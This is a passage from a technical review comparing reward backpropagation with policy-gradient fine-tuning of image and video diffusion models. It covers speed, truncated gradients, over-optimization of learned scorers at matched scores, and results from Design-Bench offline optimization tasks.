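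The measured speedup depends heavily on the target score, so neither 25 nor 200 is a fixed property of the methods. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts at 2.74 on the HPSv2 training prompts, only 0.06 below a target of 2.8. After 100 epochs (rounds of training), DDPO had reached 2.87 and AlignProp 3.30. Reaching 2.8 therefore required almost half of DDPO's total gain but only about a tenth of AlignProp's. A target of 3.0 would give no ratio, because DDPO did not reach it within those 100 epochs.

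The tasks also differ in difficulty. The aesthetic predictor's score doesn't depend on the prompt, so one general shift towards artistic pictures raises the score of every animal. HPSv2's score does depend on the prompt, and Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on hundreds of prompts in four styles. Gradient training may well find the general shift in a few dozen updates and take longer to learn changes that depend on the prompt. The baselines also differ. Black ran his own method for Clark and colleagues, while Prabhudesai and colleagues ran his public code themselves, and it's hard to know how well it suited their prompts and scorer.

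The difference in sampling noise may account for part of AlignProp's lead. AlignProp normally adds no noise after the start, which DDPO can't do. When Prabhudesai and colleagues switched to a sampler that adds noise at every step, AlignProp's score after 100 epochs fell from 3.30 to 2.97, only slightly above DDPO's 2.87. On these numbers, most of the gap in final score depends on the noise-free sampler and not on gradient access alone. But Clark and colleagues found that the two samplers gave similar results with DRaFT. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement, and a speed comparison with matched noise would be more useful than another large speedup ratio.

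Both ratios are far below the factor of about 16,000 that the linear example gives for a generator that can change every component independently. They fit better with an effective dimension in the tens or hundreds. They are only rough measurements of that dimension, because DDPO can reuse each picture for several updates and the gradient methods leave out part of the gradient.

### Video, where the baseline barely moved

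If the advantage grows with the number of directions a generator can move in, it should be larger for video than for still images. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024), in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*, tested this with VADER, which backpropagates through one denoising step and scores a random subset of the frames. Starting from an aesthetic score of 4.61 on the training prompts, VADER reached 7.31 and DDPO reached 4.63. On HPSv2, VADER went from 0.25 to 0.33 while DDPO slipped to 0.24. (Some researchers multiply HPSv2 scores by ten, which is why AlignProp's are near 3.)

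VADER started to converge within 12 GPU-hours. DDPO never reached a score at which the two methods' times could be compared, so these results give no speed ratio.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained both methods at several video resolutions and compared the scores after 100 updates. The gap widened as resolution increased. Their explanation, like the argument from dimension, is that the scorer's gradient carries more feedback at higher resolution, while a policy gradient still uses one number per video. But they had adapted DDPO's code from still images, so poor tuning could also explain why it hardly improved.

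VADER's project page, *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradient*, reports longer runs that answer part of this objection. They include a version of DDPO that makes only one update per sample and so never learns from outdated videos. VADER remained well ahead for the same computation. This makes it less likely that DDPO just needed more time, though its settings may still have been poor.

For still images, the VADER paper called the efficiency gains from gradients "not significant" and noted that methods without gradients can finish within 24 hours. Prabhudesai had reported the 25-fold speed-up a year earlier. The two statements are compatible, since a 25-fold speed-up on a day-long job saves about a day.

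### Why a longer backward pass can be slower

The full gradient accounts for every way in which the weights affect the score, so it is surprising that Clark and colleagues did better with a truncated one. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with different lengths of backward pass and got these average scores on the test prompts:

| Method | Denoising steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
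|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, plus re-noised copies | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 1, from a random late step | 0.3427 |

The gradient through the last step alone gained 0.077 over the original model, compared with 0.034 for the full gradient, and required much less computation per update. Extending the backward pass to five steps did slightly better than one, but every extension past five made the result worse.

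The gradient grew with K, as expected from a long product of derivatives. Clark and colleagues tried clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. With 50 steps, a very tight limit of 0.001 helped considerably, and a loose limit of 1,000 impeded training. With one step, limits across that range gave almost identical results. Even with tight clipping, 50 steps still did worse than one.

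The reason may be that gradients computed through many steps point in a different direction. Clark and colleagues compared the gradient through only the last step with gradients through more steps, and beyond 30 steps the two were nearly at right angles. Suppose the last step contributes a vector of length 1, and the earlier steps together contribute a perpendicular vector of length 20. Their sum is about 87 degrees from the last step's contribution. Clipping the sum to length 1 shrinks that contribution to about a twentieth of its original length, so clipping corrects the size of the update but not its direction.

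For a given draw of noise, the long gradient is the exact derivative of the score and the one-step gradient is an approximation, so a right angle doesn't prove that the long gradient is wrong. The more likely problem is that the long gradient varies so much from one picture to the next that a batch of 16 gives a poor estimate of the average. The one-step gradient is biased but varies less, and it raised the score further over 10,000 updates.

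AlignProp reports the opposite. After 100 epochs of training on HPSv2, the generator scored 2.91 with a one-step backward pass, 3.14 with ten steps, and 3.30 with a random number of steps. But when every backward pass used all 50 steps, the generator produced the same image whatever the prompt within two epochs. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe this as over-optimization, meaning that the gradient raised the score too effectively. Clark and colleagues' low score for 50 steps suggests instead that the full gradient optimizes poorly. An exploding gradient could wreck a generator before it reached a high score, so the collapse alone is not evidence of efficient exploitation.

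The results of the two image experiments shouldn't be averaged, because the experiments differed in training length, prompts and models. Clark and colleagues' one-step runs also ended with far higher scores than AlignProp's (0.3467, or 3.467 on AlignProp's scale), though AlignProp's runs may have stopped early.

VADER's project page also reports a case where shorter backward passes worked better. Backpropagating through one denoising step raised a mixture of aesthetic and HPSv2 scores from 5.05 to 5.65 over 300 updates. With ten steps, the score rose from 5.09 to 5.25 after 100 updates, then fell to 5.19 by update 300.

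Truncating the backward pass probably tilts early training towards fine detail, but it doesn't confine the changes to detail. In the videos from these runs, one-step gradients mostly changed fine detail early in training, while ten-step gradients changed the content of the scene. With longer training, both changed the content. Clark and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with one-step gradients, then used the new weights for only part of the chain when generating pictures. The weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially.

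### Flow models in 2025 and 2026

Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old model, and newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, which is the direction in which to move a noisy image. At each step, the sampler subtracts a small multiple of the velocity until it reaches a clean image. The sampler adds no noise, so policy-gradient methods can't use it unchanged.

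Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two policy-gradient methods from 2025, get around this by making the sampler random, as in DDPO. They take their update from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was first developed for language models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the general loop. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the scorer rates them. The method subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then makes a clipped update. For the earlier scores of 5.1, 5.4, 5.5 and 6.0, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the four images get weights of −1.23, −0.31, 0 and 1.54. If the scores were ten times closer together, the weights would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps updates from shrinking when the images get similar scores, but it also gives tiny differences between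 scores, including those caused by the scorer's errors, the same influence as large ones.

Policy-gradient methods use many images. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which proposes a successor to Flow-GRPO, each epoch has 64 groups of 16 images, or 1,024 in total. DRaFT's small runs use that many in 256 updates. The main results took about 90,000 GPU-hours across three generators and all the methods and scorers. The researchers also set Flow-GRPO's clipping threshold at 0.0001, which tightly limits how much one update can gain by changing the probabilities. Policy-gradient training is slow on these models partly because of this deliberate limit, so a speed comparison would depend heavily on the threshold.

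Direct backpropagation has changed too, mainly to deal with the exploding product. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on the fact that the final image equals the starting noise minus the sum of all the velocity steps. A weight can affect the image directly, by changing the velocity at some step, or indirectly, by changing the input to every later step. The indirect effects create the long product. The method first runs the sampler without recording derivatives, then recomputes the velocity at a few selected steps, keeping the direct effects and allowing at most one indirect link. Memory use therefore depends on the number of selected steps, not the length of the chain. ReFL and DRaFT-LV are special cases of this scheme. On FLUX.1-dev, the paper's three variants raised an HPSv2.1 score faster and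 further than earlier direct-gradient methods.

That result ranks ways of using the gradient against one another. *Flow-DPPO* likewise tests its method against Flow-GRPO and close relatives. Wang and colleagues call direct backpropagation sample-efficient and free of the variance of policy gradients, but they state this as background, not as a measured result. Measuring the speedup for flow models would require fixing the generator, the scorer and the GPU-hours, and tuning both methods with equal care. The ratios from 2023 are a poor substitute, because the generators, samplers and policy-gradient updates have all changed since.

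In a recent thesis, Ding compared the two kinds of method on a video generator that needs only four denoising steps, and the gradient made little difference. Backpropagating through HPSv2 for all 128 frames would have taken more than 90 gigabytes of memory, so Ding trained a small network to imitate the scorer and backpropagated through that network. The final HPSv2 score was 0.276, compared with 0.271 for DDPO. With PickScore, another model of human preferences, both methods ended at 0.207.

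DDPO did this well despite some handicaps. It trained on only the last two of the four steps, and Ding's pseudocode multiplies by the raw score without subtracting a baseline. But the gradients came from a 763,009-parameter imitation of a scorer with 632 million parameters. Both runs were also training the generator to match a slower teacher, which probably limited how far either score could rise. Ding warns that the learning curves are not comparable, because one method scored quick one-step predictions during training and the other scored finished videos. The experiment therefore gives final scores but no speed ratio. It is at least a reason not to assume that gradients from any stand-in for the scorer bring a 25-fold advantage.

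### What a speed-up leaves open

All these measurements define progress as a higher score from the scorer, so they don't show whether the two generators make equally good pictures when both reach 7.4, even though one gets there 200 times faster.

Clark and colleagues' results include a small example in which a method that learned faster on one scorer had no advantage on another. DRaFT-LV learns about twice as fast as DRaFT-1, and it finished with a higher score when Clark and colleagues trained and tested both methods on HPSv2. When they trained on PickScore and tested on HPSv2, DRaFT-LV scored 0.2870 and DRaFT-1 scored 0.2875. That difference is too small to show that the faster method did harm, and the two scorers reward somewhat different things.

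People who compared images from models trained on HPSv2 preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to DDPO's 82.4% of the time, and thought they matched the text better 63.6% of the time. This counts against the idea that the faster method must produce worse images by the end of an ordinary run. It doesn't test which method exploits the scorer's errors more severely, because the trained models had very different scores on the training prompts (3.30 for AlignProp and 2.87 for DDPO). AlignProp may have won because its score was higher and higher scores still meant better images. If DDPO had reached 3.30, its images might have been better or worse than AlignProp's.

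A faster run can also look more damaging than it is. Suppose a developer checks sample pictures every 1,000 queries. By Clark and colleagues' figures, the developer would check a DDPO run about 50 times before it reached a score of 7.4. A DRaFT run, if it needs fewer than 250 queries, would pass 7.4 well before the first check and might already be producing near-identical pictures by then. The developer would see gradual change in the DDPO run and sudden collapse in the DRaFT run, even if both generators went through the same stages. Comparing checkpoints at equal scores would avoid this mistake.

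## Whether gradients degrade images further at the same score

Nobody seems to have asked people to compare images from a backpropagation run and a policy-gradient run at the same score on the same scorer, which would be the cleanest test of severity. The closest experiments use other networks to measure variety and prompt fidelity. In these, generators trained by backpropagation lose both as their scores rise, but generators trained on scores alone can lose them too, sometimes after much smaller gains in score. Results can also differ greatly between two methods with the same kind of access, so it is hard to attribute the damage to access.

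### What to hold equal

Comparing two methods after equal computation shows which one produces better pictures for a day of GPU time. It's a poor test of how severely each method degrades images, because the faster method ends the day with a higher score. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely the damage can follow the score. Its method, soft Q-based diffusion fine-tuning (SQDF), combines the scorer's gradient with a KL penalty. The paper reports training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with different parts of the method switched off, and measures the variety of the pictures, which was 0.75 for the original model. Variety was 0.62 in the version that reached a score of 7.10, 0.58 in the one that reached 7.87, and 0.56 in the one that reached 8.06. The slowest version seems to do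 the least damage, but it may lose as much variety as the others if trained to the same scores.

Comparing at equal scores removes that problem, provided both methods reach the score. But two generators with the same average score can still differ in how often they exploit the scorer's errors. One might score 7 on every picture while the other scores 6 on half and 8 on the rest. If exploits begin at a score of 8, only the second generator produces any.

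Equal KL divergence looks more principled, since it measures how far each method has moved the generator. But Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that it compares different optimizers poorly. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score roughly followed these curves, with α and β fitted separately for each method:

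best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than the other method, both to improve the replies and to over-optimize them. The two methods' curves have different shapes, so no fixed factor converts one method's KL into the other's.

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase its KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a lot while adding very little KL. Noise in a policy gradient moves the model a lot without improving the score, as in the earlier linear example. Neither of their methods used the reward model's gradient, so their result is a reason for caution about KL as a measure, but it isn't evidence about gradient access.

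Diffusion models add another difficulty, because researchers use "KL" for different quantities. The divergence between two distributions of finished pictures is very hard to compute, so they usually add up the divergence at each denoising step. With Gaussian noise of size σ, one step contributes |μ − μ₀|²/2σ², where μ and μ₀ are the means predicted by the new and the original model. The total is an upper bound on the divergence between finished pictures, since different denoising paths can end in the same picture. If the sampler adds no noise, σ is zero and the formula gives infinity whenever the means differ. Kang and colleagues sum over all the steps, whereas Clark and colleagues use only the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions at the last step, so their numbers aren't comparable.

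Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan argue in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) for penalizing the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence, because χ² reacts much more strongly when rare outputs become common. If the one-in-a-million exploit from the theory example became the only output, the KL divergence would be 13.8 and the χ² divergence about a million. But the χ² divergence would still increase with a policy gradient's random movement, so it doesn't make different optimizers comparable.

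Comparing images at equal score is therefore the best of the three ways to measure severity, but it also requires an independent measure of quality. Most experiments use scorers that the generator didn't train on for this. HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, so an exploit that relies on CLIP's errors could raise the scores from all of them. Their agreement is thus weaker evidence of quality than it appears.

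### DRaFT, ReFL and DDPO on the same scorer

Kang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT, ReFL, DDPO and SQDF, using the aesthetic predictor and the 45 animal prompts, with three random seeds. They measured prompt fidelity with HPSv2 and ImageReward, another model of human preferences that takes the prompt into account. They measured variety with LPIPS and DreamSim, which estimate how different two pictures look, averaging each over pairs of generated pictures.

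The comparison followed each method until its score first reached 8.0, or to its highest score if it never reached 8.0. DRaFT and ReFL reached high scores, but prompt fidelity and image variety fell sharply. Under DRaFT-1, the animals gradually turned into abstract textures and the backgrounds became more alike. DDPO never reached a comparable score, but the variety of its images also collapsed quickly.

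The variety results in this experiment don't support the claim that gradients degrade images further at the same score. If anything, they count against it, because DDPO lost variety fast for a smaller gain in score. Prompt fidelity is harder to compare at a shared score, because the worst damage to DRaFT and ReFL came at scores that DDPO never reached, and Kang and colleagues plot their results without tabulating them.

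DDPO may also have failed to reach 8.0 because its training run was too short. Kang and colleagues gave it 500 updates, compared with 2,000 for the other methods, to match SQDF's running time. With batches of 64, that is 32,000 pictures if each update used a fresh batch. In Black's rerun for Clark and colleagues, DDPO needed 50,000 queries to reach 7.4. A longer run might have reached 8.0, with or without abstract textures of its own.

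DRaFT also differed in using the noise-free sampler, while DDPO and ReFL used one that adds noise at every step. If noise filters out fine exploits, DRaFT had less protection against them. ReFL's pictures deteriorated too, which suggests that the noise-free sampler isn't the whole explanation. But ReFL adds no noise after its one-call prediction, so it doesn't get the full benefit of this filtering either.

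Kang and colleagues also tried adding KL penalties to DRaFT and DDPO, at several strengths each. SQDF mostly had the better trade-off between score, fidelity and variety. The strengths were 0.03 to 0.04 for DRaFT, 0.2 to 0.4 for DDPO and 2 to 4 for SQDF, so the methods can't be compared by penalty strength either. DDPO subtracts its penalty from an already centred score, while DRaFT combines its penalty with the raw score.

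The damage from backpropagation also depends on the generator. When Kang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model, with DRaFT-1, the aesthetic score rose from 5.45 to 7.18, ImageReward barely changed (0.88 before and 0.91 after), and HPSv2 fell from 0.28 to 0.27. These averages show no sign of the animals dissolving. Variety still fell by a third, from 0.72 to 0.48 on DreamSim. SQDF, which also uses the scorer's gradient, reached a higher aesthetic score of 7.86 and kept more variety, at 0.57.

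In another recent paper, *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), Xiangwei Shen and colleagues attribute over-optimization to training only on the late denoising steps. They say they avoid it by backpropagating from any point in the denoising chain, without the long product of derivatives. They mix a clean image with known noise, so they can recover the image from even a very noisy state. Their full method, SRPO, also changes the score by adding positive and negative words to the prompt and rewarding the image according to how its score responds. They report that SRPO more than tripled FLUX's human-rated realism and aesthetic quality.

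If that result holds up, full gradient access can coincide with large gains in quality as people judge it. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on early steps and how much from the altered score, which a policy gradient could in principle also use.

### The same number of scores for each method

Kang and colleagues' other experiment holds the number of queries fixed. They treated the aesthetic predictor as a black box and allowed every method 15,360 scores. PPO with a KL penalty trained on the scores directly. SEIKO, an earlier method, and SQDF both fitted an imitation of the predictor and used the imitation's gradient. They each had two versions (bootstrap and UCB), which differ in how they estimate the imitation's uncertainty. The researchers then tested the generators on six animals that weren't among the training prompts:

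| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety (LPIPS) | Variety (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The original model has an ImageReward of about 0.93 on the training animals, and PPO and both versions of SEIKO fell far below that. PPO lost about as much prompt fidelity as SEIKO, although its aesthetic score rose only about half as much. It kept more variety, as expected at a lower score. These results don't suggest that a policy gradient degrades images less for each point of aesthetic score gained.

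The comparison between PPO and SEIKO is weak evidence. PPO's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.30 across three seeds, so three more seeds could easily change the ranking. The KL penalties also differed, at 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SEIKO.

SQDF's result is more informative. It used gradients of an imperfect imitation, yet it finished with a higher score than PPO, better prompt fidelity and more variety. Using gradients therefore doesn't necessarily make a generator's images worse. But SQDF also has a stronger penalty, a memory of earlier samples and a separate model trained to predict the finished image. PPO might improve with some of the same protections.

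### Damage under score-only training

The spread among methods that never differentiate the scorer is wide. *Explore or Converge?* trained several of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5 until each had an aesthetic score near 6.0, then compared the pictures on 12 other measures. (The paper talks of "backpropagating" the reward, but it means giving every denoising step the same final score.) These are some of its results, including those of its own method, SGPO:

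| Model or method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | FID (lower is better) | Variety (LPIPS) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.514 | 0.916 | – | 0.646 | 4.131 |
| DDPO | 6.004 | 0.897 | 95.15 | 0.601 | 6.967 |
| DPOK | 5.959 | 0.793 | 63.31 | 0.643 | 4.795 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.029 | 0.965 | 53.32 | 0.647 | 5.652 |
| TDPO | 6.072 | 0.676 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 6.050 |
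| SGPO | 5.967 | 0.998 | 49.36 | 0.653 | 4.272 |

FID here apparently measures distance from the original model's images, since the original has no FID entry. At nearly the same score, FID ranges from 49 to 101. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. DPOK, which uses a KL penalty, does better than DDPO on FID and variety but worse on ImageReward.

This spread is a problem for any comparison between one gradient method and one policy gradient method. If backpropagation reached an FID of 80 under the same conditions, its degradation would look severe next to SGPO's and mild next to TDPO's. A fair test of gradient access needs several methods of each kind, or two methods that differ only in how they estimate the gradient.

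A rough comparison across the two papers points the same way. Both start from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and report similar variety for the original model (0.646 and 0.65 on LPIPS). TDPO lost 0.129 of variety in reaching an aesthetic score of 6.07, while SQDF, which uses the gradient, lost 0.09 in reaching 7.87. The prompts and evaluation may differ between the papers, so this is suggestive at most, but it makes it hard to maintain that backpropagation always does more damage at a given score.

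Newer generators have the same problem even without any scorer gradient. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) call a score hackable if maximizing it can leave a generator worse on the true objective than the model it started from. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO and no KL penalty. One run rewarded images for accurately reproducing requested text. That score rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, while HPSv3 (a successor to HPSv2) fell from 9.70 to 8.11 and variety fell from 21.84 to 18.15. Another run used GenEval, which checks for the right objects, counts, colours and positions. GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95 in 2,000 steps, while HPSv3 fell to 6.73 and variety to 15.6.

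In both runs, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score also ended below their starting values. If these scorers are roughly right, the generators became worse overall under score-only access.

He and colleagues' explanation would apply equally to backpropagation. It uses the theory section's formula for the optimum under a KL penalty. If the original model is equally likely to produce two pictures and the worse one scores 0.2 higher, then with a penalty strength of 0.04, the optimal generator produces the worse picture e⁵, or about 148, times as often. The calculation involves the scorer's error and the original model, but not how the optimizer gets its gradient.

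Some of the damage in these runs came from GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences between scores. When He and colleagues removed the division, text accuracy barely changed (0.92 instead of 0.93), but the aesthetic score fell less, from the original model's 5.07 to 4.88 instead of 4.67. Direct backpropagation has no such step, so a comparison between GRPO and DRaFT would mix the effect of gradient access with an unrelated weakness of GRPO.

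These runs are limited as evidence about learned scorers because text accuracy and object checks are narrow by design, and neither measures beauty. A generator could therefore lose aesthetic quality without exploiting an error in the text reader or the object detector. The aesthetic runs in *Explore or Converge?* bear more directly on the question. They show smaller losses, but they also stopped after a gain of only half a point.

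### Gains that don't carry over to another scorer

Clark and colleagues' results show how far backpropagation can push a score away from other measures of quality, but they include no policy-gradient runs for comparison. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raised its average HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536. Training it on PickScore, a different model of human preferences, raised the HPSv2 score to 0.2870, a gain about a fifth as large.

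Part of the other four-fifths of the gain is probably a difference in taste rather than exploitation. HPSv2 and PickScore were trained on different sets of human choices, and HPSv2 favours colourful pictures that look less like photographs. The HPSv2 score did rise after training on PickScore, so either at least some of the improvement was general or the two scorers share an error.

The score of 0.3536 is itself more worrying than the gap. Clark and colleagues list eight text-to-image models not trained directly on HPSv2, including DALL-E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion XL. Their average scores lie between 0.2355 and 0.2786. HPSv2 learned from people's choices among pictures from generators of this kind. A generator that averages 0.3536 is probably producing pictures unlike most of those, and the score has the least to do with quality for such pictures. Clark and colleagues describe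 their HPSv2 and PickScore models as overfit to the scorers, with less variety and less photorealism.

They also saw real improvements. After training on a mixture of three scorers, the generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original did less than half the time. But the same model sometimes produced richly detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. One run can contain both real gains and exploits, and a single held-out average would not separate them.

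Clark and colleagues also ran the test in the opposite direction, training on HPSv2 and checking PickScore. Scaling down the trained LoRA weights gave a better compromise between the two scores than stopping training early. This slightly weakens the argument that a fast method is harmless because the developer can always stop it sooner, since an early checkpoint isn't necessarily the best version of the generator.

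A scorer with fewer errors might reduce the problem. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) backpropagates from a frozen vision-language model, a general model that answers questions about images, into a video generator, and claims that this reduces reward hacking. This is plausible because a broadly trained model may have fewer of the narrow errors that come from a limited set of preference labels. But the claim is about the choice of scorer rather than gradient access, since a policy gradient could train on the same model's answers. Vision-language models also have exploitable errors, as DDPO found when training against LLaVA produced written numbers.

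### Whether the exploits are of a different type

Fine texture is the exploit people most often expect from gradients, and Clark and colleagues did get cat-like textures by training against ResNet-50. They attribute the textures to the classifier. Earlier research by Robert Geirhos and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, as ResNet-50 was, rely heavily on texture. If they are right, the type of exploit depends on the scorer's weakness, and a model trained by policy gradient against the same classifier would also earn a higher score for each slightly more cat-like coat, though nobody appears to have tried this.

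The results are less clear for the incompressibility reward. With too much training, the images gained high-frequency texture and lost recognizable content, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Extra arms add edges, which are hard to compress. If that is why they appeared, backpropagation raised the score by changing the image's content as well as its texture.

Score-only training can also damage fine detail. He and colleagues describe the pictures from their GRPO runs as noisy, with blurred backgrounds and Gibbs artifacts, which are ripples beside sharp edges. In *Explore or Converge?*, DDPO's NIQE rose from 4.131 to 6.967. NIQE compares the small-scale statistics of a picture with those of natural photographs, so the rise means that the fine structure became less natural. Part of the rise could reflect a shift in style rather than damage, since the aesthetic predictor favours artwork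 and drawings differ from photographs at small scales. Style is less likely to explain noise and ripples in a picture that should show a shopfront, but these might be side effects that don't raise the score.

*Explore or Converge?* traces over-amplified detail to the late denoising steps. By then the layout is nearly fixed, so adjusting details is the only way left to raise the score. The theory section gave the same reason for expecting texture exploits from a truncated backward pass. If this explanation also holds for policy gradients, then training late steps on the final score causes the over-amplified detail, with or without gradient access to the scorer. The evidence is weak, though. Replacing the score in the late steps with a reward for staying close to the original model's image raised a measure of prompt fidelity only from 0.241 to 0.244.

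So coarse and fine damage both occur under both kinds of access, and the claim that only gradients lead to texture exploits looks wrong. It's still possible that backpropagation finds exact patterns that one particular network overrates, while a policy gradient finds only textures that many variations of a picture would share. Descriptions such as "noisy" and "abstract" can't distinguish between these two kinds of pattern.

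A fairly small experiment could test whether gradient access degrades images further at the same score. A researcher would train one generator with DDPO and another with DRaFT, using ResNet-50 as the scorer and the same noisy sampler for both, and pick checkpoints where the classifier assigns the same probability to "cat". Blurring the pictures slightly and classifying them again would then show how much each exploit depends on exact pixel values. If the probability fell much further for the DRaFT pictures, gradient access would have produced a more fragile type of exploit at the same score. Running the pictures through a second classifier would check whether the patterns work only on the network that supplied the gradient.

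## Benchmarks where the true objective can be measured

Picture quality has no exact measure, so the image experiments had to rely on human raters or on other scorers that also make errors. Some engineering problems are easier to check. A simulator can measure how fast a robot runs, and laboratory surveys have recorded how strongly every short DNA sequence binds to a given protein. A developer can fit a scorer to part of such data, search for designs with high scores and then calculate how far those scores are from the true values. Researchers have done this for designing molecules and robots and for controlling robots. In both design and control, gradient methods usually did at least as well as methods that use only scores, provided something kept the search close to the data.

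### Designing from a fixed dataset

Offline model-based optimization is the search for a good design using only a fixed set of past measurements. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) contains eight such tasks. In TF Bind 8, the design is a DNA sequence of eight letters. All of the roughly 66,000 possible sequences have been measured, and the scorer is trained on the weaker half. In Ant Morphology, 60 numbers set the size, angle and position of a four-legged robot's limbs, and a physics simulator measures the result. In Hopper Controller, the largest task, the design is the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a one-legged robot. Most tasks withhold the best designs from training, so a successful search has to leave the region where the scorer is most reliable.

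The benchmark includes one simple method with gradient access and two with score-only access. Gradient ascent starts from the 128 best designs in the training data and takes 200 steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, draws designs from a Gaussian distribution, refits the Gaussian to the highest-scoring fraction and repeats. REINFORCE adjusts a distribution over designs using the score-function estimator. Each method proposes 128 designs. The table gives the true values of the best and median designs, in that order, averaged over eight runs. Values are scaled so that 0 is the worst design in the full dataset, including the withheld part, and 1 is the best.

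| Task (variables) | Best training design | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 (8) | 0.439 | 0.977 / 0.609 | 0.953 / 0.537 | 0.948 / 0.462 |
| TF Bind 10 (10) | 0.467 | 0.657 / 0.474 | 0.670 / 0.484 | 0.663 / 0.475 |
| ChEMBL, drug molecules (31) | 0.605 | 0.307 / −1.772 | 0.085 / −1.763 | 0.164 / −1.805 |
| NAS, network architectures (64) | 0.436 | 0.433 / 0.433 | 0.985 / 0.591 | −1.895 / −1.895 |
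| Superconductor (86) | 0.400 | 0.518 / 0.476 | 0.465 / 0.379 | 0.481 / 0.463 |
| Ant Morphology (60) | 0.565 | 0.293 / 0.134 | 1.214 / −0.045 | 0.266 / 0.138 |
| D'Kitty Morphology (56) | 0.884 | 0.874 / 0.509 | 0.724 / 0.684 | 0.562 / 0.356 |
| Hopper Controller (5,126) | 1.000 | 1.035 / 0.092 | 0.604 / −0.033 | −0.020 / −0.064 |

The Hopper medians come from an earlier paper, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*.

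Gradient ascent's best design ranked first among the three methods on five tasks (TF Bind 8, ChEMBL, Superconductor, D'Kitty and Hopper) and last only on TF Bind 10, where the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Its median design also ranked last only on TF Bind 10, by 0.001, though CMA-ES ranked first by this measure on four tasks. If gradient access reliably led to worse outcomes, gradient ascent should have come last far more often.

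Gradient ascent made designs worse on some tasks. On Ant Morphology, one of its starting points had a true value of 0.565, and after 200 steps the best of all 128 designs averaged 0.293. But the median CMA-ES design scored below zero, worse than every design in the full dataset. CMA-ES also produced the best Ant designs, at 1.214, with a standard deviation of 0.732 between runs. A developer who can test all 128 candidates would prefer CMA-ES on this task, but one who can test only a few might not.

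The comparison has several weaknesses. Each method fits its own scorer, and REINFORCE uses a group of scorers where plain gradient ascent uses one. Giving gradient ascent the average of five scorers raised its best design to 0.445 on Ant and 1.586 on Hopper, so a closer match would favour it more. Gradient ascent also starts from good designs and stops after 200 steps, which may keep it nearer the data. The results include only true values, not the scores each method reached, so REINFORCE's poor result on Hopper could mean that it found a severe exploit or that it never raised the score much.

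The results on the robot and DNA tasks are the most trustworthy. For ChEMBL and Superconductor, the "true" score comes from another learned model, a random forest fitted to more of the data, which may share errors with the scorers. The ChEMBL figures also conflict, because REINFORCE is behind gradient ascent in the normalized results but well ahead in the raw ones. On NAS, gradient ascent and REINFORCE each gave the same value in every run, for both the best and the median design, which looks more like a technical failure than a real search.

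### Climbing past the best design

The 2021 paper tracked the true value after every step of gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent found good designs when the number of steps was hand-picked, but further steps soon made them worse.

Suppose, for example, that the training data lie near x = 0 and the true value is x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1. The curve is almost straight near zero, so a scorer fitted there might learn the line x. Starting from x = 0, gradient ascent with steps of 0.1 reaches the best design after 10 steps, where the true value is 0.5. After 20 steps the score is 2 and the true value is back to 0. After 40 steps the score is 4 and the true value is −4. A search that climbed the same slope using only scores, without gradients, would overshoot too.

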